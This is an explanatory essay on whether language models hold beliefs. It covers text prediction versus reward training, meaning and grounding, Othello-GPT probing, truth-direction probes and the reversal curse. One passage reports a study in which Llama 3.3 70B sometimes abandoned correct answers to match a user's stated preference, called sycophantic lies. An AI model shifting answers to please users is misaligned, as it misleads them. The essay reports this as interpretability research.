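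To see how far this is true, suppose that of 1,000 texts, 700 name Sydney as the capital of Australia and 300 correctly name Canberra. For simplicity, each city is one token, and we ignore all other continuations. The network scores each city and converts the scores into two probabilities that add up to 1, q for "Canberra" and 1 − q for "Sydney".

Training adjusts the weights by following a gradient, which gives the direction of fastest improvement. With ∇ for the gradient and p for the model's probability, the two kinds of training follow

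text prediction: the average, over the texts, of ∇ ln p(token in the text)

reward: the average, over the model's own answers, of reward × ∇ ln p(answer)

*On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes the two kinds of learning in roughly these terms. A model learning from text is trained on answers that somebody else has written. A model learning from consequences produces its own answers, and the reward determines how strongly training reinforces each one.

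The effect is easiest to see on the score for "Canberra". As *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (2026) notes, the gradient of the loss on the scores is just the predicted probabilities minus the token that occurred. A text that says Canberra therefore pushes the score up by 1 − q, and a text that says Sydney pushes it down by q. Over all the texts, the average push is

0.3(1 − q) − 0.7q = 0.3 − q

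This is zero when q is 0.3, so the model settles on 70% Sydney and 30% Canberra.

Now suppose that "Canberra" earns a reward of 1 and "Sydney" earns 0. The model answers "Canberra" with probability q, and each time it does so the score rises by 1 − q. An answer of "Sydney" has no effect. The average push is

q(1 − q)

which is positive for every q between 0 and 1. Starting from 0.3, three updates with a step size of 1 raise q to about 0.39, 0.51 and 0.63 (each update also lowers the score for "Sydney" by the same amount). Further training brings q as close to 1 as we like.

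Patel's claim has an exact version. *Diversity or Precision?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that text prediction has the same gradient as reinforcement learning on one-token episodes if a guess that matches the text gets a reward of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that token, and any other guess gets nothing. Suppose 70% of texts say "Sydney" and 30% say "Canberra", and the model's probabilities are the same. "Sydney" then gets a reward of 1/0.7 in 70% of texts, and "Canberra" gets 1/0.3 in 30% of them. Both average 1, so training doesn't shift the model toward either answer. If every match got a reward of 1 instead, "Sydney" would average 0.7 and "Canberra" 0.3, and the model would end up always saying "Sydney".

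The two kinds of training therefore belong to one mathematical family. They lead to different answers because one reward depends on what a text says and the other on which city is the capital, not because their episodes differ in length. Patel concedes that text prediction teaches a model what people are likely to say. His main argument is that this prepares it to learn from ground truth, and the example supports him. If q starts at 0.001, the average push is about 0.001, compared with 0.21 when it starts at 0.3, because a model that almost never says "Canberra" almost never earns the reward. Similarly, a model that began by producing random tokens would practically never produce a correct proof.

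### "According to a reliable encyclopedia"

The 70/30 split is the best prediction only if nothing earlier in the text indicates which answer is coming. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 texts introduce their statement with "According to a reliable encyclopedia", and that 95 of these say Canberra. After those words, the prediction with the lowest loss is 95% Canberra. The other 900 texts contain the remaining 205 mentions of Canberra, so without the phrase the best prediction is about 23% Canberra.

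Nobody has rewarded this model for being right, yet with a suitable prompt it can give the right answer almost every time. Its ordinary answer is therefore a poor guide to the information it has. Similarly, a person asked to guess what strangers will name as Australia's capital might say "Sydney" while knowing it is Canberra. The comparison is limited because the model is still predicting what encyclopedias print, even when it answers correctly. If all the encyclopedias had copied the same error, the same prompt would lead the model to repeat it.

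Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested a similar situation by training small models on mathematics problems. Each problem appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched frequencies would divide its probability equally between them. When the wrong solutions all followed a consistent false rule, the models came close to an equal split, giving the correct solution between 43.5% and 48.8%, or slightly more after adjusting for length. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59%, even when every error the generator could have made was counted against it. Smaller models showed no such preference. Krestnikov had suspected that random errors receive less probability because they are harder to compress into a rule, but two experiments designed to confirm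 this did not. The models also slightly preferred the correct solution to one other false rule, for reasons that remain unclear.

A popular misconception is more like a consistent rule than a random slip, since everyone who holds it gives the same wrong answer. When errors are scattered, the right answer can be the most common one even if most texts are wrong. If the 700 mistaken texts were spread evenly over seven cities, each city would get 10%, and a model that only matched frequencies would give "Canberra" the highest probability, 30%. Krestnikov found that comparing the right answer with one wrong answer at a time made the models' preference for truth look three to four times larger than it was.

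### Active and passive learning

Sutton's picture of natural learning starts with infants, who wave their hands and move their eyes without any examples of the correct movements to copy. Patel thought children imitate a great deal. He cited the anthropologist Joseph Henrich on Arctic seal hunting, which has too many steps for anyone to work out alone, so each generation has to copy its elders. Sutton agreed about the seals but regarded imitation as a small addition to trial and error. He pointed out that "squirrels don't go to school" but still learn all about their world.

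According to Sutton, what an animal knows is mostly of the form "if I do this, that will happen". The animal can test this knowledge by acting. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, give a similar account from neuroscience. They define a world model as a representation of an environment's hidden states and how they change, partly in response to one's own actions. For example, a child who has handled cups knows roughly what will happen if she drops one. When she later learns the word "fragile", she can connect it to something she already understands. Current AI systems tend to develop in the opposite order, starting with language and adding sight and movement later.

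A learner is called passive if somebody else selects its data. An animal, by contrast, influences what it experiences next, and curiosity can lead it towards whatever it has most to learn from. It also has a body to keep fed and warm, so some outcomes are good or bad for it without anyone specifying a reward. Its brain also starts with some structure. Cells in a rat's brain that track its position show organised activity before the rat has explored anywhere, and movement then aligns this activity with the rat's surroundings.

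All this describes how animals acquire knowledge but not what that knowledge consists of. Pezzulo and colleagues acknowledge that active and passive learning may produce similar representations of some things, such as space, and that nobody yet knows which features of animal learning are essential.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) questions whether language models are passive at all. It replies to an earlier version of the contrast drawn in *Generating meaning* (Pezzulo, Parr and colleagues, 2025), which was already circulating in 2023. Both papers draw on active inference, a theory that living things constantly reduce the difference between the sensations they predict and the ones they get, either by changing their predictions or by changing the world. Someone who expects to be warm and feels a draught can accept that the room is cold or close the window.

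Kulveit and colleagues argue that a model's outputs are actions in this sense. People publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them into other software and pick up ideas from them. Some of the results end up in text that developers use to train later models. In 2023 they described this loop as slow, because a new generation of models came out only about once a year, but they expected developers to tighten it by training on users' conversations or even updating models continuously. They see the difference from animals as one of degree.

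A closed loop need not bring a model any closer to the truth, however. Suppose 700 of 1,000 training texts say that Australia's capital is Sydney, and a chatbot trained on them always gives the likeliest answer. If people publish 1,000 of its replies and the next model learns from all 2,000 texts, 1,700 of them, or 85%, will say Sydney. "Sydney" will then be a better prediction of the text, but it will still be the wrong answer. What later models can learn from the loop depends on whether the replies are tested against the world. If users build a bookshelf from a chatbot's plan and complain online that it fell over, later models will learn from text that carries some evidence about the bookshelf.

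An animal can also tell its own effects from other events. When it moves, its brain sends a copy of the command to its senses, which helps cancel the sensations the movement causes. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a model's output becomes part of the text it reads next. A chatbot's transcript at least marks who wrote what, but a later model trained on web pages may have no way to distinguish the pages an earlier model wrote.

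### Raters, tests and proofs

Developers can give a model feedback on its outputs during reinforcement learning, without waiting for the next generation of models. Kulveit and colleagues count this as a minimal version of the loop. How much this feedback has to do with truth depends on the source of the reward.

If people rate the replies, the reward depends on what they think. Suppose that 70% of raters believe Sydney is the capital and approve of answers accordingly. The average push on the score for "Canberra" is now

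(0.3 − 0.7) × q(1 − q)

which is always negative. Without anything to hold it back, training would drive the model to say "Sydney" every time, so these ratings would do more harm than the original texts, which at least left "Canberra" at 30%. In practice developers try to keep the model fairly close to its earlier behaviour, and raters who look things up would push the other way.

Other rewards depend on outcomes that a program can check. Wu and colleagues cite correct solutions to mathematical problems and code that passes unit tests. These tests run the code and compare its results with the expected ones. Somebody has to write the tests, but a computer can then determine whether the code passes, just as it can verify a proof step by step. A program can check an answer about the capital of Australia only by comparing it with a list that a person has drawn up. According to Patel's summary,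 Sutton objects that even training with checkable outcomes takes place in environments that people have built.

*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes several methods that give a whole answer a single reward of 1 or 0. One of them, STaR, has the model produce answers, discards those that earn 0, and trains the model on the rest by ordinary next-token prediction. If the model answers our question ten times and says "Canberra" three times, those three answers become the new training text. The loss formula is the same one that led to 70/30, but it now moves the model towards the correct answer, because the training text includes only answers that passed a check.

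Conversely, training with rewards can leave a model no more connected to the facts than text prediction did. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the model reasons about what comes next in a document and is rewarded for matching the actual next passage. If the passage says Sydney, the model has to match it, even if Sydney is wrong. To know what kind of feedback a model has had, we need to know what made an answer count as a success, not just the name of the training method.

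Rewarding a model for correct answers also affects how we can interpret its probabilities. Suppose that, given all the information the model has, one answer has a 60% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance. If the model gives them in those proportions, it will be right 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). If it always gives the first, it will be right 60% of the time. The reward therefore favours giving the first answer a probability of 100%, even though it has only a 60% chance of being right.

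A base model can do better in this respect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) groups differently worded answers that mean the same thing, and finds that base models answering directly are well calibrated: answers they give with 60% probability are right about 60% of the time. Further training and step-by-step reasoning can both worsen this calibration, so training that makes a model's answers more accurate can also make its probabilities less like credences. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) tries to prevent this by adding a second reward, which trains the model so that agreement among its answers is a sign that they are correct.

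### What makes a state about Australia?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye suspect that even a model that always answers correctly might have states that are only about tokens. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that the right kind of feedback can change this. Their title adapts an older puzzle by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in which someone tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each unfamiliar word is defined by other unfamiliar words, so the learner never finds out what things the words stand for. Language models work with vectors, the long lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the network, and it is equally unclear what connects a vector to, say, a city.

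Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to be about something outside language. The state must carry information about the thing, though perhaps through a long chain of causes. It must also have the function of carrying that information, because evolution, learning or training selected it for that. Biologists similarly say that a heart's function is to pump blood, because evolution selected hearts for pumping it. Just as a heart that fails to pump is defective, a state whose function is to indicate Australia's capital misrepresents the capital if it indicates Sydney.

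Text easily satisfies the first condition, since the people who wrote about Canberra had been there or heard about it from others. The second is harder to satisfy, because next-token prediction seems to select internal states only for helping to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look to later training, and imagine judges who rank a model's replies only by accuracy. This training would preserve an internal state that carries information about which city is Australia's capital, because that state helps the model produce true answers. The state's success would then depend on facts about Australia as well as on patterns in text.

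The argument works best if the judges are good. If they share a misconception, training selects states for producing what the judges will accept. But a state can have a function without always performing it, and fallible judges who often know the answer still select for accuracy to some extent. The argument is stronger for code and mathematics, where tests and proofs depend less on anyone's opinion. Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest, more tentatively, that text prediction alone may select states for accuracy in narrow domains, such as when a model predicts legal moves in a board game by keeping track of the board.

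One critic, Jumbly Grindrod, finds it implausible that preference training could make the difference between meaning and no meaning, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive output and meaning are separate matters, since even a simple animal that does nothing very impressive can have internal states that are about its surroundings. They also deny that a body would be enough, because connecting a language model to a robot gives the model's states no new function unless engineers also train the model further on whether the robot's actions succeed.

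Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts that models inherit a connection to the world from human writing, but considers any reference they achieve derivative. Rhee thinks referring to Paris depends on a pattern of abilities, such as telling the city in France from the one in Texas, accepting corrections and explaining how Paris relates to other things. These human practices leave traces in text, which training can turn into stable structures in a network. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that most people depend on others in much the same way when they talk about enriched uranium. This seems right, but people who rely on others for one word have usually learned many other words by dealing directly with the things they refer to.

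None of this amounts to belief. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that groups of cells in a mammal's brain represent edges in what it sees without knowing anything about edges. In a Brains Blog post about their paper, they add that a model's states may not match human concepts at all. A state might track what a careful writer would say the capital is, which is something between what the capital is and what most people say it is.

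### Fixed weights

Because a chatbot's weights normally stay fixed after training, a correction lasts only as long as the transcript that contains it. If a user convinces a chatbot that the capital is Canberra, it may say "Sydney" again in a new conversation that has no record of the old one. Sutton contrasts this with a new employee, who gradually learns what particular clients like and how the company works. The kind of system he favours would store such lessons directly in its weights.

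Patel agrees this is a serious gap, but thinks learning within a conversation already resembles what is missing. He suggests that a model might learn to retrain itself on selected material when a problem is too big for one conversation. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he took developers' spending as evidence that the gap remained. They were paying for special environments in which models could practise using a web browser or a spreadsheet, which would make little sense if models were about to learn such skills the way a person does.

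More reinforcement learning of the present kind would not close the gap. As Patel notes in his reply to Sutton, an episode may run to tens of thousands of tokens and end in one reward. If that reward is either 1 or 0, it conveys at most one bit of information. Animals learn from everything they notice along the way. Sutton agrees, and says that an animal builds its model of the world mainly by predicting what it will observe, with reward as a small but crucial part. Language models also learn mainly by prediction, but animals predict what will follow from their own actions and go on learning from the results.

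A believer may not need to be able to change permanently. People with severe amnesia may be unable to form lasting new memories. They can follow a conversation and accept a correction, then forget it by the afternoon. We still think they have beliefs, since they keep the ones they formed earlier and use them all the time. But we would hesitate to say that they now believe what we told them this morning. Similarly, a chatbot's fixed weights don't show that it lacks beliefs, but it might accept something for the length of a conversation without coming to believe it in the way that we would.

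### A different state or different evidence?

Suppose two networks end up, by coincidence, with exactly the same weights. Developers trained one only to predict text. The other also went through years of tests in which false answers reduced its reward. If both run in the same chatbot program, they will respond to every message with the same probabilities, including messages that correct them.

If belief is a pattern of dispositions, or whatever best explains and predicts behaviour, then either both networks have beliefs or neither does. Shanahan would presumably agree, since he concluded from his thought experiment that the finished product matters more than how it came about. Representationalists may disagree among themselves. If a state gets its content from its present role in the network, the two networks are again alike. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state in the second network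 may be about Canberra while its exact duplicate in the first is not, because only the second has the right history. Some philosophers count this against such theories, because it seems odd to credit one network with a belief and deny it to the other when no test of what they can do would tell them apart.

Even if history matters, having learned from text is not enough to rule out belief. The leading chatbots have also been trained with rewards for accuracy, at least on some subjects, and this is the kind of history that Coelho Mollo and Millière require. To exclude belief on these grounds, Sutton would have to show that all beliefs must come from acting in the physical world. His examples of infants and squirrels show only that many beliefs come about that way.

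Training history matters much more as evidence. When a chatbot says that Paris is the capital of France, it might have a state that tracks which city is the capital or one that tracks what people usually write. Either would produce the same answer, so we can't learn much from the answer about which it has. If we also know that its training rewarded correct answers to questions that most people get wrong, it is more likely to have a state that tracks the facts. If it learned only from text, we have less reason to expect such a state, though the encyclopedia example shows that we can't exclude it. We may therefore have better grounds for ascribing beliefs about whether a program will run than beliefs about Australian geography, even to the same chatbot.

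## What has been found inside models

A chatbot's answers and training history are only indirect evidence about the states inside its network. Researchers who have a network's weights can read and change every number in it, so they can also look for those states directly. The best-known early success involved a board game.

### A board inside a move predictor

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the position, and one move can change many squares.

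Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on the move lists of 20 million Othello games played with random legal moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc (the four central squares start full). The training data did not include the rules, a picture of the board, or anything to indicate that C4 is next to B4. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. To check that it had not just memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

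Li and colleagues then looked for the board with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal activity. They ran the network on part of a game, recorded the numbers at one of its layers, and trained a probe to tell from these numbers alone whether each square was empty, black or white. On positions not used to train the probes, the best ones got 1.7% of squares wrong. Probes of the same kind got about 26% wrong when the network had random weights, so receiving the moves is not enough to make the board this easy to read from a network's activity.

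Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses what the probe finds. As Goldstein and Levinstein point out, the network's numbers might only preserve the list of moves, and the probe might have learned the rules and worked out the board from that list. So Li and colleagues edited the numbers until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, and let the network finish its calculation. Its predictions fitted the edited board, whereas they should still have fitted the real game if the network made no use of an internal board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) gives the figures for 1,000 test positions. Measured against the moves that would be legal on the edited board, the predictions contained an average of 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

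The edits worked even for boards that no legal sequence of moves could produce. This matters for Hattiangadi and Schoubye's suspicion that a model's states can only be about tokens. If the internal board were just a summary of the moves so far, it is hard to see why the network would respond sensibly to such boards.

Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to read the board. They used linear probes, which only multiply the network's numbers by fixed weights and add them up. In the original study, such probes got more than 20% of squares wrong because Li and colleagues had trained them to tell black from white. The network instead represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, which makes sense because the rules are the same for both colours. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to label squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", the probes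 were up to 99.6% accurate. The researchers could then flip a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, which left 0.10 errors on average. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost the same accuracy, 99.5%, and *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven different language models also learned the board.

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the legal moves often appear at an earlier layer than the complete board. The network may use a shortcut, since late in a game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves. Editing its internal board still changed its predictions in these positions, so it seems to use both the shortcut and the board. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence that Othello-GPT works out moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules, not a few general ones.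 They also cite a study by Keyon Vafa and colleagues in which models did well on existing tests although their internal models, including their maps of a city, were not fully coherent.

Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to predict text can learn to represent what the text is about and use that representation to make its predictions. Shanahan had doubted that anything in a network could be sensitive to more than the text. But Othello is an easy case. The moves completely determine the board, so the network never needs information that its input lacks. Every game in the main training set is legal, whereas ordinary text is full of mistakes, such as the claim that Sydney is Australia's capital. The researchers also knew exactly what to look for. Goldstein and Levinstein add that the rules of Othello, like those of a grammar, make some moves acceptable and others not, so a network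 that models them may not be modelling anything physical.

Adam Shai and colleagues trained networks on sequences from processes with hidden states that the sequences only partly reveal. They found that the networks contained something close to the probabilities an ideal observer would assign to each hidden state. These resemble credences more than next-token probabilities do. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that linear probes could read the locations of real places and the dates of real events from Llama 2, a language model trained on ordinary text.

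### Looking for a mark of truth

A network could represent where Canberra is without representing whether any sentence about it is true. So several groups have looked for an internal signal that distinguishes true sentences from false ones.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that tracking the truth can help a model predict text. Like Millière and Buckner, they deny that a system's training objective determines how it works. Suppose the training text includes an atlas, the answers to a quiz, and a novel in which one character always lies. A network that marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true can use this mark to predict that the atlas and the quiz answers will match the sentence and that the liar will deny it.

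This shows that an internal marker of truth would be useful to networks, but it doesn't show that they have one. A marker of what most people accept would also be useful, and it would work better for predicting a conversation among people who think Sydney is the capital of Australia. Herrmann and Levinstein claim only that truth-tracking is a "live hypothesis", which researchers have to test.

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on a network's internal activity as it processed statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", each labelled true or false. Collin Burns and colleagues had already tried to find a probe without using labels, by looking for one that rated a statement as probably true when it rated its negation as probably false, and vice versa. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction, a fixed pattern of change in the network's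 numbers that leads from false statements to true ones. Researchers generally take these numbers from the last token of the statement because, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains, by then attention has brought in information from the whole input.

Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's statements contained no negations. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly the level of guessing. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not help. The method of Burns and colleagues also proved fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann rephrased sentences with negations.

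Later work suggests why. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) reports that Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler found that networks represent truth in two dimensions, one of which depends on whether the statement is negated. An imaginary network with only two numbers shows the effect. The first number is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones. The second is 1 if the statement would be true with any "not" removed, and −1 if it would be false.

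| Statement | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Sydney is not the capital of Australia | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Both numbers distinguish the top two statements equally well, so a probe trained only on those statements may use the sum of the numbers. The sum separates the top two perfectly but is 0 for both negated statements, so the probe can't tell those apart. A probe trained on all four statements would learn to use just the first number. The network had a signal for truth, but the first probe's training sentences did not distinguish it from something else.

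*Social Priors* (2026) used this approach on Qwen3-32B, a Chinese open-weight model. It fitted one direction to four sets of 354 statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, half of them negated. It measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 1.0 for both ordinary and negated statements.

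*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested whether wording alone reveals which statements are true. It trained a classifier on the words, with no access to the network. After training on statements about cities, with and without negation, the classifier scored 0.50 on negated statements about translations. Marks and Tegmark's probes had scored 0.96 and 0.99 on the same test in two sizes of Llama 2. Wording does not explain the probes' high scores, so the probes must depend on something the network added.

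### Four standards for a belief-like representation

A signal that separates true from false sentences is not enough to show that a model has beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They focus on internal states because in 2024 they considered a model's behaviour too limited to reveal its beliefs. Agents that carry out long tasks now provide more behavioural evidence.

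**Accuracy.** The representation should mostly be right about matters on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs so well. Similarly, researchers interpreting an unfamiliar language start by assuming that its speakers are right about whether it is raining. Once researchers studying a model have a method that works for true beliefs, they can look for false ones, including those that researchers have planted.

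Othello-GPT's representation of the board easily meets this standard, and so do the better truth probes on simple facts. But researchers can only test a truth probe's accuracy on settled questions, where truth coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe. A probe that detected any of these instead of truth would get nearly the same score.

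In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement, including facts about the world, such as the boiling point of water, and facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. Shanahan had argued that a model does the same thing when it completes a sentence about Neil Armstrong and one about Frodo, and the signal these probes detect does treat real and fictional facts alike. That signal may indicate agreement with the relevant texts rather than truth about the world. But people also answer "true" if a quiz asks whether Frodo carried the Ring, and Ying and colleagues found other directions that work for only one kind of statement.

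The representation should be coherent. It should be roughly consistent and should not depend on how we phrase a statement. If a network marks "The cup is to the right of the dog" as true, it should also mark "The dog is to the left of the cup" as true. The same method should work for "Paris is in France", "Proust was a French author" and the two joined by "and". Coherence is not enough by itself, because a representation of what most Westerners believe may be quite coherent too. Herrmann and Levinstein think this is why the method of Burns and colleagues failed.

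The early probes did badly by this standard because of negation. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether the probes or the networks were at fault. They altered statements by adding typos, translating them into French or Spanish, or rearranging them into Yoda's word order from *Star Wars*, and trained new probes on the results. If truth were still easy to read from the networks, the new probes should have found it. In all, they trained over 2,000 probes on ten models.

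One type of new probe handled negation well, which suggests that the earlier problem lay in the old probes. The other changes did reduce performance. In Llama 3.1 8B, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, and all got worse as the wording became less like ordinary text. The decline was just as steep for questions that the model normally answered correctly. It was slight in one small model, Gemma-3 4B, and steepest in the largest, Llama 3.1 70B, so using a larger model did not solve the problem.

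A person who knows that Paris is the capital of France will still know it after reading "The capital of France, Paris is". If a network's signal fades when the word order changes, it seems to depend partly on the wording and not just on the fact. However, *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple statements generalised well, including to question answering. Haller and colleagues also concede that some of their changes to the sentences, such as random punctuation, rarely occur in ordinary use. People may hesitate over a garbled sentence too, because they aren't sure what it says.

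**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading the representation work for every subject, from cities to numbers to job applicants. Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that this requirement is partly for our convenience. A network that tracked truth in a different way for each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but we would have no single signal to check on a new question.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested 16 models and found that probes that sorted statements only into true and false transferred poorly, apparently because they relied on misleading cues. Probes with more than two categories did better. Small models may also lack a single signal for truth where they lack the facts. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* reports that the more facts a model was unable to produce, the less one direction captured of what a full linear probe could find.

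Ying and colleagues found a sharper failure of probes in Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after the user had claimed relevant expertise and stated a preferred answer. The model sometimes switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths could hardly distinguish these switches from cases where it kept its answer, with an AUC of about 0.55. Ying and colleagues call the switches sycophantic lies, but some may have been changes of mind, since it can be reasonable to defer to someone with a doctorate in the subject. In those cases, we would not expect the network to represent its new answer as false.

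A probe trained on all the kinds of statement, including the switched answers, worked well on each kind. Ying and colleagues conclude that networks contain both general and specialised directions, and that earlier studies disagreed because a probe trained on one subject picks up a mixture of both. So there is a fairly uniform signal, but researchers may need examples from a new kind of case to find it.

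For a representation to count as a belief, the network should use it as one when determining its output. Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board meets this condition well, because changing it changes the model's moves in the way we would predict. An equivalent test for representations of truth is harder to design, because what someone does with a belief depends on what else they believe and want. For example, an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from having true beliefs, but they will say different things.

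Marks and Tegmark asked a network whether a statement was true or false, and shifted its activity along their truth direction to see whether the answer changed. This test can connect the signal to only one task, labelling statements. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a test closer to ordinary belief, in which a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If we changed how the network internally marks "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false, it should recommend the newspaper.

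Ying and colleagues shifted Llama 3.1 8B along several specialised truth directions and a general one while it assigned probabilities to a right and a wrong answer for each of 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specialised directions multiplied the ratio of the right answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 1.05. The general direction multiplied it by about 0.93, making the model slightly worse at favouring the right answer.

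Thus the most uniform direction did badly on use, while the specialised directions that did better on use were by design not uniform. These were small effects in one small model, and the general direction may have done harm because it mixed factual truth with agreeing with the user. Still, nobody has yet done for truth what Li and colleagues did for the Othello board. Herrmann and Levinstein think that if no representation meets the four standards, saying that language models have beliefs would not be very useful. Someone who defines belief by dispositions need not accept this, since behavioural evidence could then be enough.

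### From representation to belief

Goldstein and Levinstein take five conditions from philosophical theories of representation and argue that language models meet all of them. Probes show that a model's internal states carry information about the world, and editing those states changes what the model writes. The states also have a structure that mirrors what they represent. GPT-3, for instance, gave sensible numerical colour codes for blues after seeing a few examples of shades of red matched to their codes.

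The fourth condition, from Fodor, is that the states interact in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. Goldstein and Levinstein cite the maps of space and time in Llama 2, and a small network that learned to add numbers on a circle, as we add hours on a clock. The network first memorised its examples, then developed a general method and discarded the memorised answers. The last condition is that some process selected the states for their function. Goldstein and Levinstein think training does this by keeping whatever reduces the loss. Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that text prediction usually selects for more than predicting text.

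They conclude that there is strong evidence that language models represent the world. This seems right for two of the five conditions, carrying information and, in the cases where researchers have made edits, affecting output. But much of the evidence for the five conditions comes from different systems. Researchers found the board in Othello-GPT, the colours in GPT-3, the places in Llama 2 and the addition in a network that only adds. To show that a chatbot has a representation that meets all five conditions, they would have to find a single state in one system that meets them all.

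Goldstein and Levinstein do not decide whether language models have beliefs. Representationalists also require a belief to play the right role, and Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that a state could count as a belief if it guides a model's output under one prompt but not under another. They still think the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers can examine a network far more thoroughly than a brain.

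Fodor would have required a belief to have reusable parts as well as the right effects. In his language of thought, inner sentences are built from such parts, so anyone who can think that Burundi is south of Rwanda can also think that Rwanda is south of Burundi, by putting the same parts in a different order.

Truth probes can't show whether a network has such sentences, because they classify a whole statement as true or false without revealing how the network represents its parts. Othello-GPT's representation of the board does have parts, and researchers can change one square without changing the rest. But researchers probing it have found nothing that corresponds to "not", "or" or "if". It might represent that E6 is black and that F5 is white, but not that either E6 is black or F5 is white.

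There is better evidence that larger models combine separately stored facts. Goldstein and Levinstein describe work that traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this to answer questions. The same concepts were active whether the text was in English, French or Chinese, as we would expect if they were not tied to particular words.

Other results count against the idea that models store facts as inner sentences. A model that has learned "A is B" may fail when it needs "B is A", a problem researchers call the reversal curse. If it had stored the fact as a sentence with reusable parts, it should have been able to start from either end. This evidence is not conclusive. People too can find it easier to recall something in the order they learned it, and Goldstein and Levinstein note that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni have argued that neural networks can combine parts systematically.

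Some representationalists disagree with Fodor and think that our beliefs are more like a map than a list of sentences. A map shows the arrangement of many things at once and has no separate symbol for "or". Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board has a suitable form by that standard, although the network uses it only to predict the next move.

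## False facts planted in a model and true ones it gives up

Anyone who finds Burundi to the south of Rwanda on a map has also found Rwanda to the north of Burundi. But a language model that learns a fact from text may be able to use it in only one direction, a limitation known as the reversal curse.

### From A to B but not from B to A

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, taught GPT-3 facts about people who do not exist, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Each of these facts appeared in 30 wordings, always with the description before the name. The largest version of GPT-3 gave the right name 96.7% of the time when it was given the description, but the right description only 0.1% of the time when it was given the name. Facts taught with the name first were just as hard to reverse. Larger models were no better at reversing facts than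 smaller ones, and it didn't help to include other facts in both orders so that the models could pick up the pattern.

Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but when given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it answered that Tom Cruise's mother was Mary Lee Pfeiffer but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, presumably because few texts mention her before him.

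The loss formula shows how this can happen. Take the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*", and treat the name and the title as one token each. The only part of the loss that connects them is

−ln p(*Abyssal Melodies* | Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of)

The model has to predict the name before it reaches the title, so nothing in the loss for this sentence depends on

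p(Uriah Hawthorne | The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is)

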